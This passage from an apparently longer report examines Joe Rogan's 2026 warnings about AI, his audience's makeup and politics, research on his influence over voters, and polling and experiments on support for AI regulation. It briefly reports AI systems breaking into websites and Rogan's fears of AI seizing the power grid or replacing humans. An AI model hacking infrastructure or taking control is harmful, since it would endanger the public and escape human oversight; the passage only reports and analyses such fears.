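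By the autumn of 2026 Rogan sounded more frightened. He told the comedian Sam Morril "I think we're in trouble" in an episode released on 29 September, according to indy100's *Joe Rogan shares his fears over the future of AI*. People thought it was manageable while AI systems were only breaking into websites, he said, "but what about when they take over the power grid?" Gladstone had imagined an attack on a power grid in 2024, but that is a standard example in discussions of cyberwar, and the real break-ins in the summer of 2026 are enough to explain why he was thinking about hacking.

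Rogan's fear of AI put him at odds with President Trump, whom he had endorsed on the eve of the 2024 election. RadarOnline's *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI* (2026) set his remarks beside Trump's. Trump had called the recent warnings a "hoax" and said he saw "tremendous self-policing" by the companies. Reports of the Morril episode don't mention Rogan asking for any particular law.

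Rogan seems to have gone further in a conversation with another comedian, Sam Tallent. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير جديد يتعلّق بالذكاء الإصطناعيّ*, he called AI "digital life" and predicted that it will replace humans as the dominant species within five to ten years. He also reportedly warned that a foreign country in control of a superintelligent system could disable American infrastructure and paralyze the population. The article is a weak source for what he said because it is in Arabic and credits Russia Today, a Russian state broadcaster.

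That last fear could have come straight from the brothers. The rest reflects Rogan's interest in new forms of life and simulated worlds, which he had also asked them about, and it works against what they wanted. He reportedly thought it was already too late to stop AI from taking over society, and someone who believes that has no reason to support licenses, tighter security or any other measure. Rogan seems to have retained the brothers' fear better than their remedy.

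### Who was listening

Surveys of different groups agree that Rogan's audience is mostly young and male. Morning Consult's *Few Politicians Have Appeared on Joe Rogan’s Podcast* (2022) polled self-described fans. Edison Research's *Who Joe Rogan Listeners are Likely to Support in the Election* (2024) covered weekly listeners five months after the brothers' first episode. *The Joe Rogan Effect* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) used software to record what a panel of Americans played between January 2023 and October 2025.

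| Source | Group or activity measured | Men's share | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | Avid fans | About 70% | About 70% under 45 |
| Edison Research | Weekly listeners | 80% | 51% aged 18 to 34 |
| Ash and colleagues | Time spent watching | 83.4% | Median 35 |

The rising share of men may not be a trend, because the figures variously measure avid fans, weekly listeners and hours of viewing. A man who watches every episode counts once in a survey but many times in a measure of hours.

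Rogan's audience is more politically mixed than its reputation suggests. Edison Research found that 32% of weekly listeners considered themselves Republicans, 27% Democrats, and 35% independents or something else, yet 54% leaned toward Trump and only 26% toward Kamala Harris. Even if every Republican listener leaned toward Trump, at least two in five of the listeners who did so didn't consider themselves Republicans. In 2022, Morning Consult similarly found that Rogan's fans leaned heavily Republican, although almost half hadn't voted for Trump in 2020.

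*Podcasting the Crisis of Masculinity* (2025), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, describes Rogan's listeners as a group that crosses party lines and tends to share a suspicion of institutions and official knowledge, a readiness to believe in conspiracies, and particular attitudes toward gender and race. It draws on two national samples, of 2,907 people in 2022 and 1,000 in 2023.

A Gallup analysis reported by Semafor is consistent with this. Four in ten people who listened to Rogan and other influencers on the right strongly supported the right of people with radical views to protest peacefully against the government, compared with 28% of Republicans overall. The figure combines Rogan's listeners with those of other influencers, so it is only a rough guide to the views of his audience.

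This audience's distrust of institutions was an obvious drawback for the brothers, because people who suspect institutions will resist a new federal agency. It was also a less obvious advantage, because such people are ready to believe that powerful companies hide dangers from the public, which is most of what Gladstone's anonymous lab employees alleged. Believing a story about Chinese spies only requires them to extend their distrust to another government.

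An analysis from Good Authority, a political science site, gives reason not to treat Rogan's show as simply conservative. It covered 30,000 transcripts from 274 popular podcasts in 2024, and in the handful of leading shows it described in detail, left-leaning episodes were about as common as right-leaning ones. Ash and colleagues examined Rogan's transcripts from 2011 to 2025 and found that he often praised Bernie Sanders and took a left-wing populist line until 2020, then moved markedly toward Trump and right-wing populism from 2021. Both findings can be true, because a show can have politically varied conversations while its host's praise for politicians shifts to the right.

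### Can Rogan change what his listeners think?

Ash and colleagues have the best evidence that Rogan can influence his listeners. They needed something unrelated to local politics that made people in some places listen to him more, so they used the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), where he is a commentator. When a UFC event comes to an area, young men there search for Rogan more often and spend more time on his podcast.

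They then looked at which party's primaries people voted in. Suppose, for example, that after an event, the Republican share of primary votes in the host area rises by 5 points among young men and by 2 points among women and older men, a difference of 3 points. If the same difference is 1 point in places without an event, the estimated effect is 2 points.

Ash and colleagues found that UFC events had no average effect over the full period because two effects cancelled out. Up to 2020, the events raised young men's turnout in Democratic primaries when Sanders was running, and in 2024 they raised it in Republican primaries when Trump was running. Car races and boxing matches had neither effect.

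A UFC event could also have moved young men toward Trump in 2024 without any help from the podcast. Dana White, who runs the UFC, is a friend of Trump's and spoke at his party's conventions, and Trump has often attended fights to loud applause. The UFC's ties to Trump can't explain the earlier shift toward Sanders, which is the paper's more convincing finding.

That finding doesn't easily extend to AI policy. Rogan praised Sanders and Trump in many episodes, and voters could act on that praise by voting for them. The brothers had one episode that month, Rogan ended it undecided, and no candidate was campaigning on licensing AI models. If anything, the paper suggests that what Rogan repeats over several years matters more than what a guest tells him once. Researchers could use the same transcripts to check whether he talked about AI differently after May 2024, but Ash and colleagues coded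 them only for politicians and populism.

### Polls and experiments on the argument itself

Most Americans were already worried about AI and wanted more regulation when the brothers first went on the show. TIME cited polls by the AI Policy Institute in early 2024 in which more than 80% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and 77% of voters wanted the government to do more. The institute campaigns for regulation, and it is easy to agree that something "could" happen. Neither figure shows how much people cared or whether they would accept licensing as the solution.

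The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, less than three months after the episode, and published the results in 2025 as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly six in ten feared that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, while about one in five feared it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Rogan's difficulty with the brothers' proposal was therefore a common one, since many people want somebody to control AI but doubt that the government can.

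The military may be an exception. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI in the public interest, roughly the same share as for university researchers. Fewer had that much confidence in the civilian government. The brothers tended to praise security officials and disparage regulators, which fits this pattern and may have helped them persuade listeners, whether or not they intended it. But the survey is eight years old and covered the general public rather than Rogan's listeners specifically.

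Zhang and Dafoe also ran an experiment that comes close to testing the national-security framing. They randomly assigned people to read a message about staying ahead of China in AI, the dangers of an arms race, or humanity's common interest, or to read no message. Then they asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race.

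Only the warning about an arms race had much effect, and it lowered support for military investment. The message about staying ahead of China had little effect, perhaps because people already agreed with it. Most participants saw no conflict between investing and cooperating, and supported both. Rogan's listeners may likewise have felt no need to choose between beating China and slowing down, even though much of the debate over Gladstone's plan is about whether the United States can do both.

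Another worry about the brothers' approach is that talk of catastrophe may distract people from more ordinary problems such as biased software and lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. So the brothers probably did little to reduce concern about those ordinary problems. The result also suggests that a case built on deepfakes or lost jobs would have begun with more public concern behind it than one built on extinction.

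Neither experiment compared Gladstone's argument with a different argument for the same policy. To do that, a researcher would describe the same licensing law to everyone, give half of them the argument from theft and weapons and the other half an argument from ethics or jobs, and ask whether they support the law. If about half of people support it to begin with, the researcher would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. Testing only Rogan's listeners would take more than 3,000 of them, which is more than the total number of listeners and non-listeners in either national sample in *Podcasting the Crisis of Masculinity*.
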